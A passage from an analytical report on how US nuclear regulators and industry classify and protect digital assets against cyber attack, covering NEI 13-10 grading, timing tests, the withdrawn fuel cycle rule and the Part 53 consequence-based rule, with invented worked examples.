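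The example is a little lenient. NEI accepts the corporate telephones as independent because the local telephone company controls them, without considering whether both methods ring the same phones. For control (g), NEI writes little more than that the system falls under the company's cyber security plan and that auditors review the program. NEI presents these entries as examples of acceptable documentation, so other licensees could reasonably write as little.

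NEI applies a lighter test to balance-of-plant assets than to indirect ones, without a timing analysis. It relies on the accident analyses and operator training that Gross also cited, and on the safety equipment being isolated from these assets. The isolation matters most because the analyses and training assume that the safety equipment still works.

Under the 2020 changes, a turbine-side device moves to the heavier balance-of-plant group, regardless of plant size, if it is neither disconnected nor behind a one-way link, or if it sits outside the protected area. Devices in that group must meet control (c), which requires isolation, so the licensee must isolate the device or document additional controls that make up for the connection.

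Direct assets include the speed controller on an emergency diesel generator, the pressure instruments that trigger a reactor trip, and the security alarm server. Licensees can still save work on these, because one control, such as a site-wide training program, can cover many assets, and an asset can inherit protection from another device. The guide also has tables for types of simple device that show whether each technical control applies and why. A licensee that finds that a certain model of pressure transmitter fits a type can tell other licensees, but they must confirm that their own units have the same digital features.

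Of the five devices in the earlier example, the fax machine belongs in the emergency preparedness class, if it is still on the list. The feedwater controller is a balance-of-plant asset if reactivity is the only reason for listing it. The badge-access workstation is a direct asset, because an intruder can walk through a door seconds after an attacker changes a badge's permissions. The plant process computer could be an indirect asset if operators check it often enough against independent gauges. The handheld calibrator is harder to classify. A false calibration might go unnoticed until a technician used a different tool, perhaps more than a year later, so a licensee would struggle to show that it could catch the error in time.

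### Taking the timing test apart

Indirect assets cannot harm a safety or security function "prior to their compromise or failure being detected and compensatory measures being implemented". The licensee must document the time available before harm, a detection method supported by procedures, a way to compensate in every operating mode, and a technical justification that detection and compensation can be completed in that time.

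As arithmetic, the test is:

time to detect + time to act < time to harm

Each of these needs more care than the formula suggests.

**Time to harm** is the shortest time in which an attacker could damage the function. The licensee may take it from existing analyses, but engineers usually wrote those for accidental failures. For example, a calculation of how fast a room heats up when its fans stop will overestimate the time if the attacker can also turn on the heating. If the time varies with the plant's operating mode, the licensee has to use the shortest.

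**Time to detect** is the longest an attack could go unnoticed. If staff find problems on their rounds, this time includes the interval between rounds, because an attacker may strike just after one.

**Time to act** runs from the first suspicion until a substitute is working, including the time to find the right person and equipment.

The four steps do not include independence. The guide requires it for emergency preparedness alternatives but does not require the means of detecting an indirect asset's compromise to be independent of the asset. A careful licensee has to add this condition, because an attacker who controls a device can usually control what its display shows. One criterion comes close to requiring it, since a device cannot be indirect if it is the only indicator staff rely on for a safety-related or security decision.

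The criteria in Revision 5 also have a flaw in their wording. One requires that the asset's compromise "would not have an adverse impact" on safety-related or security functions. Another requires that staff be able to detect the compromise before it has an adverse impact. Read literally, the first makes the second unnecessary. Revision 2 avoided this by ruling out only a "direct impact", and Revision 5 makes sense only if the reader puts "direct" back.

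It is also unclear when the clock starts. The guide measures from the moment of compromise, but an attacker might plant code in March and use it in July, and engineers cannot calculate how long an attacker will wait. The practical approach is to start both clocks when the equipment begins to malfunction. The guide leaves room for this by referring to detecting a "compromise and/or failure". A device can then pass even if it contains an intruder's code, as long as staff would catch the effects in time.

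### A ventilation controller that passes and then fails

As an example, suppose a digital controller runs the cooling for a room of reactor protection cabinets. The controller is not itself safety-related at this plant, and it has all seven baseline controls. The times in this example are invented.

If the cooling stops, the room takes 10 hours to become too hot for the cabinets to be reliable. An operator visits every 4 hours and reads a wall thermometer that has no connection to the controller. The temperature takes half an hour to rise enough to look wrong. In the worst case, the attack starts just under half an hour before a visit, the operator sees nothing unusual, and the next visit is 4 hours later, so detection takes at most 4.5 hours. Confirming the fault, opening the doors and setting up portable fans takes another 1.5 hours. The total is 6 hours, so the controller passes with 4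 hours to spare.

If the operator still visits every 4 hours but reads the temperature from the controller's own display, an attacker who stops the cooling can keep the display at its normal value. The visits then detect nothing, and the first sign of trouble may be a failing cabinet. This makes the controller a direct asset unless the plant puts the thermometer back.

| Assumption | Time to harm | Longest time to detect | Time to act | Result |
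|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thermometer, read every 4 hours | 10 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.5 hours | Passes |
| Controller's own display, read every 4 hours | 10 hours | No limit | 1.5 hours | Fails |
| Separate thermometer, read every 12 hours | 10 hours | 12.5 hours | 1.5 hours | Fails |

With the separate thermometer, visits must be less than 8 hours apart. A manager who later lengthens the interval to save labor could move the device into another class, even though the device itself hasn't changed. Licensees can change such intervals, and industry guidance from July 2023, available from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covers how to tailor the frequency of security controls using evidence such as audits, benchmarking and new technology. For an indirect asset, any longer interval also requires redoing the timing analysis.

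### Hours saved at a plant with 1,500 assets

This estimate is an illustration, and none of the hours come from a real plant. Suppose the catalog has 100 controls and an engineer needs 15 minutes to decide and record how an asset meets each one, which comes to 25 hours per asset. Suppose also that a fifth of the assets are direct, counting both security computers and safety-related equipment.

| Class | Assets | Hours each when graded | Total, full catalog | Total, graded |
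|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 300 | 25 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Indirect | 500 | 8 | 12,500 | 4,000 |
| Balance of plant | 400 | 3 | 10,000 | 1,200 |
| Emergency preparedness | 300 | 4 | 7,500 | 1,200 |
| All | 1,500 | | 37,500 | 13,900 |

Grading saves 23,600 hours, or 63 percent. At 2,000 hours a year, that is nearly twelve years of one person's work.

Grading saves much less if the plant groups similar devices, which it can do with or without grading. Suppose ten devices share each assessment and an engineer spends 2 hours confirming that each device fits its group. The full catalog then takes 6,750 hours and the graded method 4,390, so grading saves 2,360 hours, or 35 percent. On these numbers, grouping alone saves more than grading alone. But grouping works only where a plant has many similar devices, and a list that runs from door locks to diesel generators won't divide evenly into groups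 of ten.

Both estimates leave out the cost of implementing and maintaining the controls, which may well be larger. A licensee that grades an old controller as indirect might be able to keep it even though it can't enforce a password rule.

### Several devices, busy operators and hidden routes

An attacker could compromise several devices at once, while the licensee tests them one at a time. NEI addresses this partly by never counting redundancy when choosing a class, so a plant can't grade a controller as indirect because it has a duplicate. For emergency functions, the backup must not depend on equipment whose compromise would also disable the main method. The baseline limits on connections and portable drives also make it harder for an attacker to reach many devices at once.

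None of this requires the licensee to consider combinations of indirect assets. Suppose the plant has four rooms like the one in the example, each with its own controller, and one crew has to set up the fans in each room in turn. If all four rooms lose cooling at once, the operator may not discover it for 4.5 hours, and the crew then needs 6 hours to deal with them all. In that case the last room is safe only after 10.5 hours, half an hour too late, even though each controller passes when assessed alone. A licensee could catch this by repeating the calculation for all the devices that one crew would have to handle.

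Relying on people to notice a problem is another weakness, since operators have other things to do, especially during an attack. The guide requires the licensee to have a written detection method with procedures, checks frequent enough to catch a problem before it causes harm, and a justification that an inspector can read. For emergency preparedness assets, the licensee must also train people to use the alternative. These requirements are adequate for a routine thermometer check but weaker for balance-of-plant assets, where the licensee relies on operators' training without having to show how long their response would take.

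Finally, an attacker might use a device only to reach something else. For indirect assets, controls (b) and (c) address this well because they ban wireless links and require isolation for the asset and whatever is connected to it. Control (d) covers the portable drive. The guide exempts telephone exchanges, radios and servers that collect security logs from the isolation requirement because they cannot work without outside connections. The guide requires that the communication systems not offer a route into isolated equipment, but it sets no such condition for the log servers.

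Emergency preparedness assets are less protected against overlooked pathways because they do not need controls (a) to (c). Control (e) stops a licensee from adding new pathways, but nothing in (d) to (g) requires it to look for existing ones. The plant depends on the analysis it did when it built the list, and on barriers around the more important equipment. If that analysis missed a cable between the emergency call-out computer and a safety network, grading the computer will not reveal it.

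### Inspectors use the grades too

Since January 2026, a device's grade has also affected how likely an inspector is to look at it. Under NRC's *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10 Cybersecurity* (2026), a team spends a week at each site every three years and picks three critical systems, one each from safety, important-to-safety and security equipment. The team may leave low-consequence assets, including the balance of plant, out of its sample and may limit emergency preparedness and important-to-safety assets to 10 percent.

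For safety equipment, the NRC suggests that inspectors use a numerical measure of consequence that NEI 13-10 lacks, the Birnbaum value. It is roughly how much the yearly chance of core damage would rise if a given component failed, and anything above one in a million counts as significant. If a plant's estimated chance of core damage is 10 in a million per year, and it would be 12 in a million with a certain pump out of action, the pump's value is about 2 in a million, so its controller is worth inspecting. The measure does not work for guards or emergency radios, so inspectors ask what the plant would have to do to compensate if the function were lost.

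Concentrating on the most important equipment is a reasonable use of 70 hours. But a device that a licensee has wrongly graded as balance of plant now gets lighter controls and is less likely to be in the sample. NEI's assessment form has lines for an initiator, a reviewer and a final approver, and for some devices those signatures may be the only check on the grade.

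## Starting from consequences: the fuel cycle facility rule that was never issued

At a reactor, a licensee mostly considers consequences after a device is on its list of critical digital assets, when deciding how much protection the device needs. In 2017 the NRC staff proposed that plants that make reactor fuel instead start with a short list of specific harms, then look for the computers an attacker could use to cause them. The Commission never published the proposal.

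### What can go wrong at a fuel plant

Fuel cycle facilities process uranium for use in reactors. A conversion plant combines uranium with fluorine to make uranium hexafluoride, a solid that turns to gas when heated. An enrichment plant spins the gas in centrifuges to increase the proportion of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that splits most easily. A fabrication plant makes the enriched uranium into ceramic pellets and seals them in metal tubes.

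Fresh uranium gives off very little heat, so these plants have no equivalent of a reactor core that melts if cooling stops. Much of the danger is chemical, because uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air to form hydrogen fluoride, which is highly toxic. In 1986 an overfilled cylinder burst while being heated at a conversion plant in Gore, Oklahoma, and the fumes killed one worker. Enriched uranium can also start an accidental chain reaction, called a criticality, if too much of it collects in one place. A criticality at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, killed two workers in 1999.

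Some fuel cycle plants hold highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a thief could use in a weapon. Enrichment plants hold classified information, which a spy could steal without taking any uranium.

In the NRC's *Draft Backfit Analysis and Documented Evaluation for Proposed Rule* (2017), which examined the new burden on existing licensees, the staff counted eight facilities that the rule would cover and sorted them by the material they held:

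- Three were Category I, meaning that they held or would hold a "formula quantity" of weapon-usable material, roughly 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 2 kilograms of plutonium.
- None was Category II, the class for material of moderate strategic significance.
- Four were Category III, with low-enriched uranium. One of these, URENCO's enrichment plant in New Mexico, also held classified information.
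- One was a conversion plant, Honeywell's in Illinois, which had no enriched uranium.

One of the three Category I plants, which was to make fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium, never opened. The Department of Energy canceled it in 2018.

### From a draft order to a draft rule

An NRC working group set up in 2010 found that many fuel plants had put most of their cybersecurity effort into the office network. According to the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Analysis for Proposed Rule* (2017), some of the networks that ran the uranium processes had weaker protection than the office networks. Plants relied heavily on fences and locked doors to protect the process networks, had little ability to detect an intrusion, and kept network drawings that did not appear to match the actual connections.

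The staff took the problem to the Commission in SECY-14-0147, a 2014 paper the NRC has not made public because it contains security-related information. One option was to impose requirements by order. According to the NRC's *Draft Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact for Proposed Rule* (2017), the draft order would have required each plant to form a cyber security team, inventory its digital assets, isolate some of them and control portable drives.

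On March 24, 2015, the Commission rejected the order and told the staff to write a rule as a high priority. It asked for a "disciplined, graded approach" to identifying digital assets and a graded, consequence-based approach to protecting them. It also told the staff to treat cyber security as one part of a site's security, since a locked door may already protect a computer.

The NRC staff decided against extending 10 CFR 73.54 to fuel plants. Reactors are similar enough for one set of requirements to fit them all, but a centrifuge plant and a pellet factory have little in common, so the staff drafted a new section, 73.53. After 12 public meetings and visits to four plants, the agency's executive director, Victor McCree, sent the draft to the Commission on October 4, 2017, in the NRC's *Proposed Rule* (2017), usually cited as SECY-17-0099.

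### From a named harm to a protected computer

The method began with "consequences of concern", the harms that a licensee's cyber program had to prevent. *Requirements for cyber security at nuclear fuel cycle facilities*, the NRC staff's 2016 draft of the rule text, divided these harms into four types.

| Type | Facilities | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Latent, design basis threat | Category I | Radiological sabotage; theft of a formula quantity; loss of control and accounting for that material |
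| Latent, safeguards | Category II | Unauthorized removal of material of moderate significance; loss of control and accounting for it |
| Active, safety | All | A radiation dose of 25 rem or more to anyone; an intake of 30 milligrams or more of soluble uranium by anyone outside the controlled area; a chemical exposure that could do serious, lasting harm to anyone |
| Latent, safety and security | All | The same three safety harms; loss or unauthorized disclosure of classified information |

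With an active consequence, the attack itself does the damage, as when someone takes over a controller and overheats a container until it bursts. With a latent consequence, the attack disables something the plant relies on, and nobody is hurt until something else happens. For example, an attacker might disable the cameras before an accomplice climbs the fence.

The thresholds came from regulations the plants already had to meet, which was one of the proposal's strengths. Most had already done an integrated safety analysis, in which engineers identify possible accidents, estimate the harm from each, and designate the equipment and procedures that prevent it. A licensee could start from that analysis instead of an inventory of every computer.

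However, the NRC staff pointed out that many of these analyses cover only equipment failures, while a compromised device may also act in unintended ways. The regulations did not require licensees to consider malicious acts in these analyses.

Next, the licensee had to identify every digital asset whose compromise "would result in a consequence of concern", except assets in classified systems that another federal agency had accredited. When the NRC later explained the reactor rule, it used "could" instead of "would".

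For latent harms, however, the test was less strict than it sounds. The draft defined a latent consequence as the compromise of "a function needed to prevent" the harm, so losing the function was enough. A licensee at a Category I plant therefore could not exclude the cameras by arguing that a thief would also have to get past the guards. This is close to the adverse-impact test for reactors, except that each function had to prevent one of the few harms on the list.

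The licensee then asked whether the plant had another way to prevent the harm associated with each remaining asset. This could be another digital asset already protected from cyber attack, or an existing feature, such as a guard force or a physical barrier, that could prevent the harm equally well. An asset with such an alternative needed no cyber controls under the rule, while one without it was classed as a "vital digital asset".

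The NRC would have offered this credit for every kind of function. In 2020, the staff first accepted alternate means as a reason to leave devices at reactors off the list, but only for some classes of equipment.

The controls for a vital asset would depend on the type of consequence its compromise could cause. An asset whose compromise could help someone steal weapon-usable uranium would need a more comprehensive set than one that protected less dangerous material. The licensee would have to write procedures showing how it met each control. If a control stopped working, the licensee would have to take temporary measures, such as disabling the asset or watching it more closely.

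The order of the steps was also sensible. The licensee would first submit a cyber security plan describing its method. Only after the NRC approved the plan would the licensee have to identify its vital assets, with six months to do so and 18 months to carry out the whole plan. Reactor licensees had built their lists with much less notice of what the NRC would accept.

The method was weaker on attack pathways. The staff justified the rule partly with an attack on an unnamed water treatment plant, which Verizon's security consultants had investigated. Intruders found passwords in readable text on an internet-facing business application. They used the application to reach the controllers that set the chemical doses and the flow of water, and valves moved without explanation for 60 days. A licensee applying the draft rule would certainly have identified the controllers. It is less clear that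 it would have identified the business application, because the draft covered an asset's support systems but had no separate item for routes into it. If the licensee missed the application, it would have had to rely on the controllers' own protections to stop the intruders.

### Five devices at a fuel plant

A hypothetical Category III fabrication plant with no classified information receives low-enriched uranium hexafluoride in steel cylinders, heats them to release the gas, and turns the gas into powder for pellets. Five of its devices are a controller for the cylinder heater, a gauge that measures uranium concentration in a tank, a system that runs the cameras and alarms, a computer that tracks the uranium inventory, and a fax machine for emergency notices to the county.

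An attacker who controlled the heater could burst a cylinder and release toxic fumes, so the heater's controller can cause an active safety consequence. The plant has a backup controller that would cut the heat, but it is on the same network and has no cyber protection, so it doesn't count as an alternate means. The heater controller is therefore vital, and by the same reasoning so is the backup. If the licensee secured the backup and could show that it would prevent a rupture, the licensee could stop treating the main controller as vital and protect one device instead of two.

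Operators use the gauge to prevent a criticality by keeping too much uranium from building up in the tank. But at this plant, before anyone moves the solution, a technician also takes a sample by hand and tests it on an instrument with no network connection. If the test reliably catches a buildup in time, the gauge isn't vital.

The other three devices can be excluded without considering alternatives. Theft and loss of accounting were consequences of concern only at Category I and II plants. Compromising the cameras or the inventory computer would therefore cause no consequence of concern at this plant, unless the licensee also relied on them for safety, for instance by using the inventory computer to limit how much uranium staff could store in one room. The fax machine prevents none of the listed harms at any plant.

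| Device | Category III plant | Category I plant with the same equipment | Association test of 73.54, if it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder heater controller | Vital | Vital | Listed |
| Uranium concentration gauge | Not vital, because of the hand sample | Not vital, for the same reason | Listed |
| Cameras and alarms | No consequence of concern | Vital unless guards can fully replace them | Listed |
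| Inventory computer | No consequence of concern | Vital unless a protected alternative exists | Listed |
| Emergency fax machine | No consequence of concern | No consequence of concern | Listed |

Under the association test, the licensee lists all five devices because each relates to safety, security or emergency preparedness. Under the proposed rule, it would have listed only one, plus the heater's backup. The narrower reading of 73.54 that the NRC adopted in 2021 would remove some devices from the list but not the cameras, which perform a security function at any plant.

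The fax machine is an example of what the shorter list could leave out. The reactor rule covers emergency equipment, but in the draft 73.53 the latent consequences covered only functions needed "to prevent" harm. The staff's regulatory analysis used broader wording, referring to functions needed to "prevent, mitigate, or respond". That wording would cover an evacuation alarm, but a licensee could argue that the draft rule did not.

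Crediting guards creates a different problem. A Category I licensee might reasonably say that patrols could replace a failed camera system, and separately say the same about the door alarms and the motion sensors. If an attacker disabled all three at once, the same patrols would have to replace all of them. The draft text did not require the licensee to count how many times it had relied on the same guards.

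### Twelve assets and half a million dollars

The NRC staff estimated that a fuel plant would have 12 vital digital assets on average, whereas reactor licensees had hundreds or thousands of critical ones. The figures are not quite comparable, because the fuel plant estimate excludes devices with an alternate means, which would still have been on the plant's list of identified assets but without the cyber controls.

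The staff estimated that each plant would spend about $550,000 on set-up and then $152,000 a year. Over 25 years, the eight plants would spend about $35 million before discounting. Much of the set-up cost did not depend on how many vital assets a plant had. Writing the plan would cost about $88,000 and analyzing the digital assets about $149,000, so a licensee would spend about $237,000 before protecting any of them.

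The set-up cost depends heavily on the estimate of 12 vital assets. The staff allowed about $112,000 for procedures and $120,000 for hardware and software changes, or around $19,000 per vital asset. If a plant had 100 vital assets at the same unit cost, its set-up cost would be about $2.2 million, four times the staff's estimate.

The staff acknowledged that they had no data on how many vital assets licensees would identify. They ran a simulation to test the uncertainty, but it varied only the labor hours and the spending on training and equipment, not the number of assets. Even so, the average result for training and equipment across the industry was $2.9 million, compared with the staff's best estimate of $1.6 million. The NRC had badly underestimated the length of the reactor lists in 2009, so a skeptical reader had reason to doubt the figure of 12.

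The benefits were even harder to estimate. The staff put the cost of a single event at between $138,900, for one person receiving a threshold dose of radiation, and $886 million, for a worst-case chemical release. With future costs discounted at 7 percent a year, the rule would cost the industry and the NRC together about $22 million. Preventing one worst-case release would save about 40 times that amount, but preventing one threshold dose would save less than 1 percent of it. The staff thought they could not estimate how often such attacks would occur, so their conclusion that the benefits outweighed the costs rested more on a judgment about the threat than on a calculation.

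An agency can impose a requirement without weighing the cost if the requirement is necessary for adequate protection of the public. The staff put the provisions on the design basis threat and classified information in that class, so only the safety provisions had to justify their cost.

### Objections from the industry and the reviewers

In a letter of October 19, 2016, NEI objected mainly that the rule would impose cyber requirements on plants outside the design basis threat, which applies only to Category I. The NRC staff agreed that it would, but replied that the security orders of 2002 and 2003 already required every fuel plant to protect against cyber threats. This was a weak answer, since the staff themselves described the cyber provisions of those orders as generic and admitted that the NRC had never explained how to meet them. The better answer was that the proposal did not hold Category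 III plants to the full design basis threat. It dropped theft and sabotage from what those plants had to guard against and kept the accidents that could poison or irradiate someone.

NEI also wanted the rule to reflect the outcome of its pending petition to narrow 73.54. The staff promised to consider any effect on the rule once the NRC had decided the petition. The NRC denied it in August 2021, so the outcome gave no reason to narrow the fuel cycle rule, but the Commission still did not act on the proposed rule.

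The industry's other complaints were about cost, staffing and the work of screening so many devices. The staff revised the cost estimates and added a less burdensome screening method to the draft guidance. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that advises the Commission, shared NEI's concern about screening. In June 2017 it recommended that the NRC publish the proposal for comment, but it wanted more specific guidance on ruling out components by general principles instead of examining every one. A licensee might, for example, rule out every device in a building that never holds enough uranium for a criticality or enough chemicals to hurt anyone.

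The Committee to Review Generic Requirements, an internal NRC body that checks new demands on licensees, endorsed the package in August 2017. It asked the staff to show clearly that the cost justification rested on numbers rather than qualitative arguments. Two advocacy groups also took part in the public meetings and generally supported having a rule.

McCree's paper raised three further questions for the commissioners, including whether the rule might conflict with the Defense Department's manual on protecting classified information, which the NRC helps to write.

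NRC security rules usually protect the public, not the people on the site, but the staff had included harms to a single employee because a criticality could kill workers without affecting anybody outside. The staff contrasted this approach with the Department of Homeland Security's program for chemical plants, which applied to any facility holding more than a set quantity of a listed chemical. A quantity is much easier to check than a possible exposure, but a licensee cannot determine from it which computers matter.

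The last question was whether a licensee should be able to avoid the rule by redesigning its networks. Under the proposal, a plant that rebuilt its networks to eliminate all vital digital assets would still need a cyber security team, an approved plan and regular reviews. The staff reasoned that somebody has to check future changes to the plant. This is a good reason to keep the duty to review changes, but a weaker one to keep the whole program. Keeping the whole program would also have removed much of a licensee's incentive to isolate its equipment properly.

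### Two withdrawals

While the fuel cycle paper was before the commissioners, the NRC dropped a parallel effort for holders of radioactive materials, such as hospitals, universities and companies that use radiation to inspect welds. According to its notice, *Cyber Security for Byproduct Materials Licensees* (2018), the agency had surveyed the licensees with the most dangerous quantities of these materials and studied four groups of digital equipment: security systems, software-controlled devices such as industrial irradiators, inventory records and emergency communications.

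The staff concluded that these licensees relied on locks, barriers and people as well as digital assets, so a cyber attack would not disperse material or expose anyone to radiation "without a concurrent and targeted breach" of the physical protection. The NRC decided that the threat did not warrant a rule and planned an advisory notice on good practice instead.

The reasoning amounts to crediting alternate means for a whole industry at once. It is hard to reconcile with the fuel cycle proposal, which the same executive director had signed seven months earlier. That proposal treated an attack that mattered only in combination with a physical assault as a latent consequence of concern, and the staff considered protection against it necessary at Category I plants. The nature of the material explains some of the difference, since a formula quantity is enough to interest a bomb maker. Fuel plants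 also face active consequences, which an attacker can cause without an accomplice on the site. The staff's conclusion is less convincing for a gamma knife, which aims radiation at a patient's brain, although the NRC had limited its review of medical software to its own authority and left the rest to the Food and Drug Administration.

The fuel cycle proposal remained with the Commission for nearly eight years. On July 9, 2025, Carrie Safford, the Commission's secretary, told the staff that the Commission had "approved the staff's request to withdraw the subject SECY paper". The staff were to recommend "a path forward on this proposed rule" as part of their work on Executive Order 14192, "Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation", and Executive Order 14300, which directs the reform of the NRC.

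The memorandum gave no reasons. The Commission withdrew a paper and left the fate of the rulemaking open, but its request for advice under a deregulation order does not suggest that it expected a new cyber rule. The NRC does not appear to have published either the staff's recommendation or a notice of discontinuation like the one in 2018. In March 2026, the agency still described the rule as under development on its fuel cycle cyber security web page.

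In June 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its fuel cycle and materials licensing rules. According to Power Magazine, the agency called the package "deregulatory", and it would amend Parts 30, 37, 40, 51, 70, 72 and 140. Exchange Monitor's *NRC to make 'sweeping changes' to nuclear fuel licensing* reported that it includes streamlined licensing for plants that reprocess spent fuel. The proposal is unlikely to revive the cyber rule, which would have gone into Part 73, because it does not amend that part. Nuclear News' *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (2026) reported that the NRC published a separate proposal on security requirements at about the same time. Any new cyber duty for fuel plants would fit better there.

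### What protects the plants without the rule

Every fuel plant remains subject to the security orders of 2002 and 2003 or to equivalent conditions in its license. These require each plant to evaluate its computer networks for "cyber terrorism" and address vulnerabilities "as necessary". According to the NRC, most licensees responded that a cyber attack would have little effect on emergency response and that they would monitor network security.

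Category I plants must also defend against the design basis threat, which includes a cyber attack, but the regulations do not specify how. Plants with classified information must protect it under Part 95 of the NRC's rules, and the Department of Energy sets cyber requirements for the classified computers. Those requirements do not cover the cameras and electronic locks that secure the rooms where the computers are kept.

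The remaining protection comes from guards, barriers, safety equipment and whatever cyber measures a company chooses to take. Some of this is probably quite effective, especially mechanical safety equipment that an attacker cannot reach through a network. But the NRC cannot enforce voluntary measures unless they are part of the license. As of 2017, it had never inspected a fuel plant's cyber security, and no regulation required a licensee to identify which of its computers an attacker could use to cause a criticality or a chemical release.

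## Consequence tests written into the reactor rules

On March 30, 2026, less than nine months after the Commission let its staff withdraw the fuel cycle paper, the NRC published a reactor rule that follows the same order, starting with named harms and turning to the computers later. The rule, 10 CFR 73.110, is part of Part 53, a new licensing framework that Congress had asked for. The 2009 cyber rule was developed around large water-cooled reactors. Part 53 also has to fit reactors cooled by helium or molten salt, and some small enough to build in a factory. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* lists "graded security requirements" among its main features, meaning that requirements get lighter as the possible harm gets smaller.

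### Two harms and a choice of rules

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, a licensee must protect its computers against cyber attacks that could cause either of two consequences:

- harm to the safety, security and emergency preparedness functions that digital assets perform to prevent a release exceeding the off-site dose limits;
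- harm to the security functions of digital assets that are "necessary for implementing the physical security requirements" of Part 53.

The dose limits are the ones set for accidents a reactor's design must withstand. They allow a person up to 25 rem at the edge of the plant's exclusion area over any two hours, and up to 25 rem at the edge of a wider zone over the whole release.

The second consequence has no dose limit, so networked cameras that a plant needs to meet its physical security requirements are in scope even if no accident at the plant could harm anyone off site.

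Both consequences changed after the draft stage. In the NRC's *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2024), a draft guide to the rule, the second consequence covered digital assets "used" for physical security. The final text replaced "used" with "necessary", which is narrower, because a camera that duplicates a guard's view is used but may not be necessary. The first consequence referred only to "functions" in the draft, and the final text added the reference to safety, security and emergency preparedness. That addition doesn't fit the sentence well, because an emergency radio does not prevent a release. The staff include emergency equipment for the same reason as under 73.54, but the sentence does not state that reason. The word "prevent" caused the same problem in the draft fuel cycle rule.

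Section 73.110 keeps the phrase "associated with" but applies it more narrowly. Its licensees identify systems associated with functions that prevent an attacker from causing one of the two consequences, rather than with any safety function, as under 73.54.

The older rule requires "high assurance" of protection and the newer one "reasonable assurance". Neither rule defines its phrase, and the difference may be smaller than it sounds. In *Modernizing Security Requirements*, the NRC (2026) described the existing framework under 73.54 as providing "reasonable assurance", although 73.54 itself requires "high assurance".

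A more practical difference is that 73.110 requires a licensee to include its analysis of which assets need protection in the cyber security plan it submits for approval. Under 73.54, the licensee keeps that analysis on site for inspectors. Plants building their lists in 2012 had to guess what the NRC would accept, but a 73.110 applicant should find out before it has a license.

Only Part 53 licensees may use 73.110, and they may choose 73.54 instead. Today's plants hold licenses under the older Parts 50 and 52, so they must follow 73.54.

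### From the whole plant to a single device

Regulatory Guide 5.96, the NRC's *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), describes one acceptable method. The licensee examines the whole facility, then its functions, then its systems, and stops as soon as it can show that a cyber attack cannot cause either consequence.

At the facility level, the licensee assumes that an attacker can take over digital functions and make them malfunction. It considers at least six kinds of event: loss of control over reactivity, excess pressure, loss of coolant, fire, the breakup of a spinning machine such as a turbine, and an electrical fault. For each, it asks whether an attacker could make a known accident worse or cause one that the safety analysis never considered. It can take into account features that an attacker cannot reach through a network, such as cooling by natural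 circulation, analog instruments and mechanical relief valves. If the dose could still exceed the limit, the licensee can change the design or go on to the next level.

The licensee does the same for intrusions, assuming among other things that the digital alarms fail without any sign of failure. In the staff's worked example, thieves have to haul away 29 drums of fuel pebbles to get 10 kilograms of uranium-235, which takes them about half an hour. That gives an outside force time to arrive, but only if somebody notices the thieves. To detect them, the staff proposes an analog sensor on the road to the emergency gates, which would sound in the alarm station even if the attacker controlled both digital alarm systems. The example is not entirely consistent, since it allows responders up to 30 minutes in one place but assumes in another that the building delays the thieves by only six minutes.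 It still shows how bulky fuel and one simple sensor can make security depend less on computers.

At the function level, the licensee assumes that any attacker who gains access succeeds, so it analyzes only access. For each function, it checks physical contact, wires, wireless links and portable devices, and it considers suppliers separately. To block a route here, the licensee needs a measure that works without action by a person or a digital system, such as a ban on wireless equipment, a one-way data link or a room that nobody can enter while the reactor runs.

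The staff illustrate this with an accident that begins with a small leak in a helium-cooled reactor. The attacker's path involves four functions: isolating the leak, running the plant through its control system, tripping the reactor and providing forced cooling. The control system is the hardest to close off because operators need to access it and send it commands. The staff find every attack route blocked or removed only for the reactor trip, and the licensee may take credit for that.

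If some scenario still has an open route at every stage, the licensee assesses individual systems. A system is critical if it performs one of the threatened functions, relies on or supports one, or could harm one if compromised. The licensee may then grade systems as most critical, least critical or not critical. It may grade a system as least critical if it can show that alternate means would perform the function. An emergency system can be excluded altogether if its alternative is independent, is not open to the same attack, and appears in the emergency plan or a procedure the plan describes.

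The licensee turns to individual devices last. It lists every digital component that shares a security zone with a critical system, unless it can show that the component meets none of the criteria for a critical system, does not need to be in the zone and offers no route to anything critical. It then works out the attack in technical detail and picks controls from a catalog, which may be the one plants already use under 73.54. A 73.54 licensee starts on its list of devices in the first months, while some 73.110 licensees may never need to write one for the reactor side.

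### When the design prevents the harm

A digital asset needs no cyber controls of its own if the facility analysis shows that no attack could lead to either consequence. The licensee still has some duties, and the guide gives three different accounts of them.

In the most lenient account, the cyber security plan "would be limited to documenting the risk analysis". Another passage lists five continuing duties: analyzing changes before making them, training staff, managing cyber risks, reviewing the plan and keeping records. The strictest also calls for the licensee to monitor the design features it relies on, prove by modeling or testing that they work, and control their supply chain.

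The strictest account makes the most sense. In the staff's example, an attacker who compromises a calibration tool at its supplier can put an analog protection system out of adjustment, much as with the handheld calibrator. A licensee that avoids the cyber rule by installing analog equipment still has to worry about its maintenance tools.

Changes to the plant matter even more, because a licensee that replaces a mechanical valve with a digital one in the twentieth year of operation may lose the reason for excluding a whole class of computers. The staff call the process for reviewing changes "vital" for plants that rely on their design to justify such exclusions.

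The guide also leaves a gap by not requiring licensees to consider cyber scenarios together with physical events, such as explosives destroying a passive cooling feature or somebody tampering with an analog system. The physical security rules deal with explosives, but an attacker can plan the cyber and physical parts of an attack together. A design that keeps the dose under the limit when all its computers misbehave might not do so if an intruder has also blocked a vent.

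The dose test does not apply to a factory that loads fuel into a reactor before shipping it. The manufacturer must protect the digital assets it needs for physical security, radiation monitoring and preventing an accidental chain reaction, whatever the type or quantity of fuel.

### Turbine controls at a small reactor

Suppose a small pressurized-water reactor produces 250 megawatts of heat and 80 megawatts of electricity. After a shutdown, water circulating by natural convection carries the decay heat, about 16 megawatts at first, into a large pool without pumps or outside power. An attacker takes over the turbine's digital controls. The plant and the doses below are invented.

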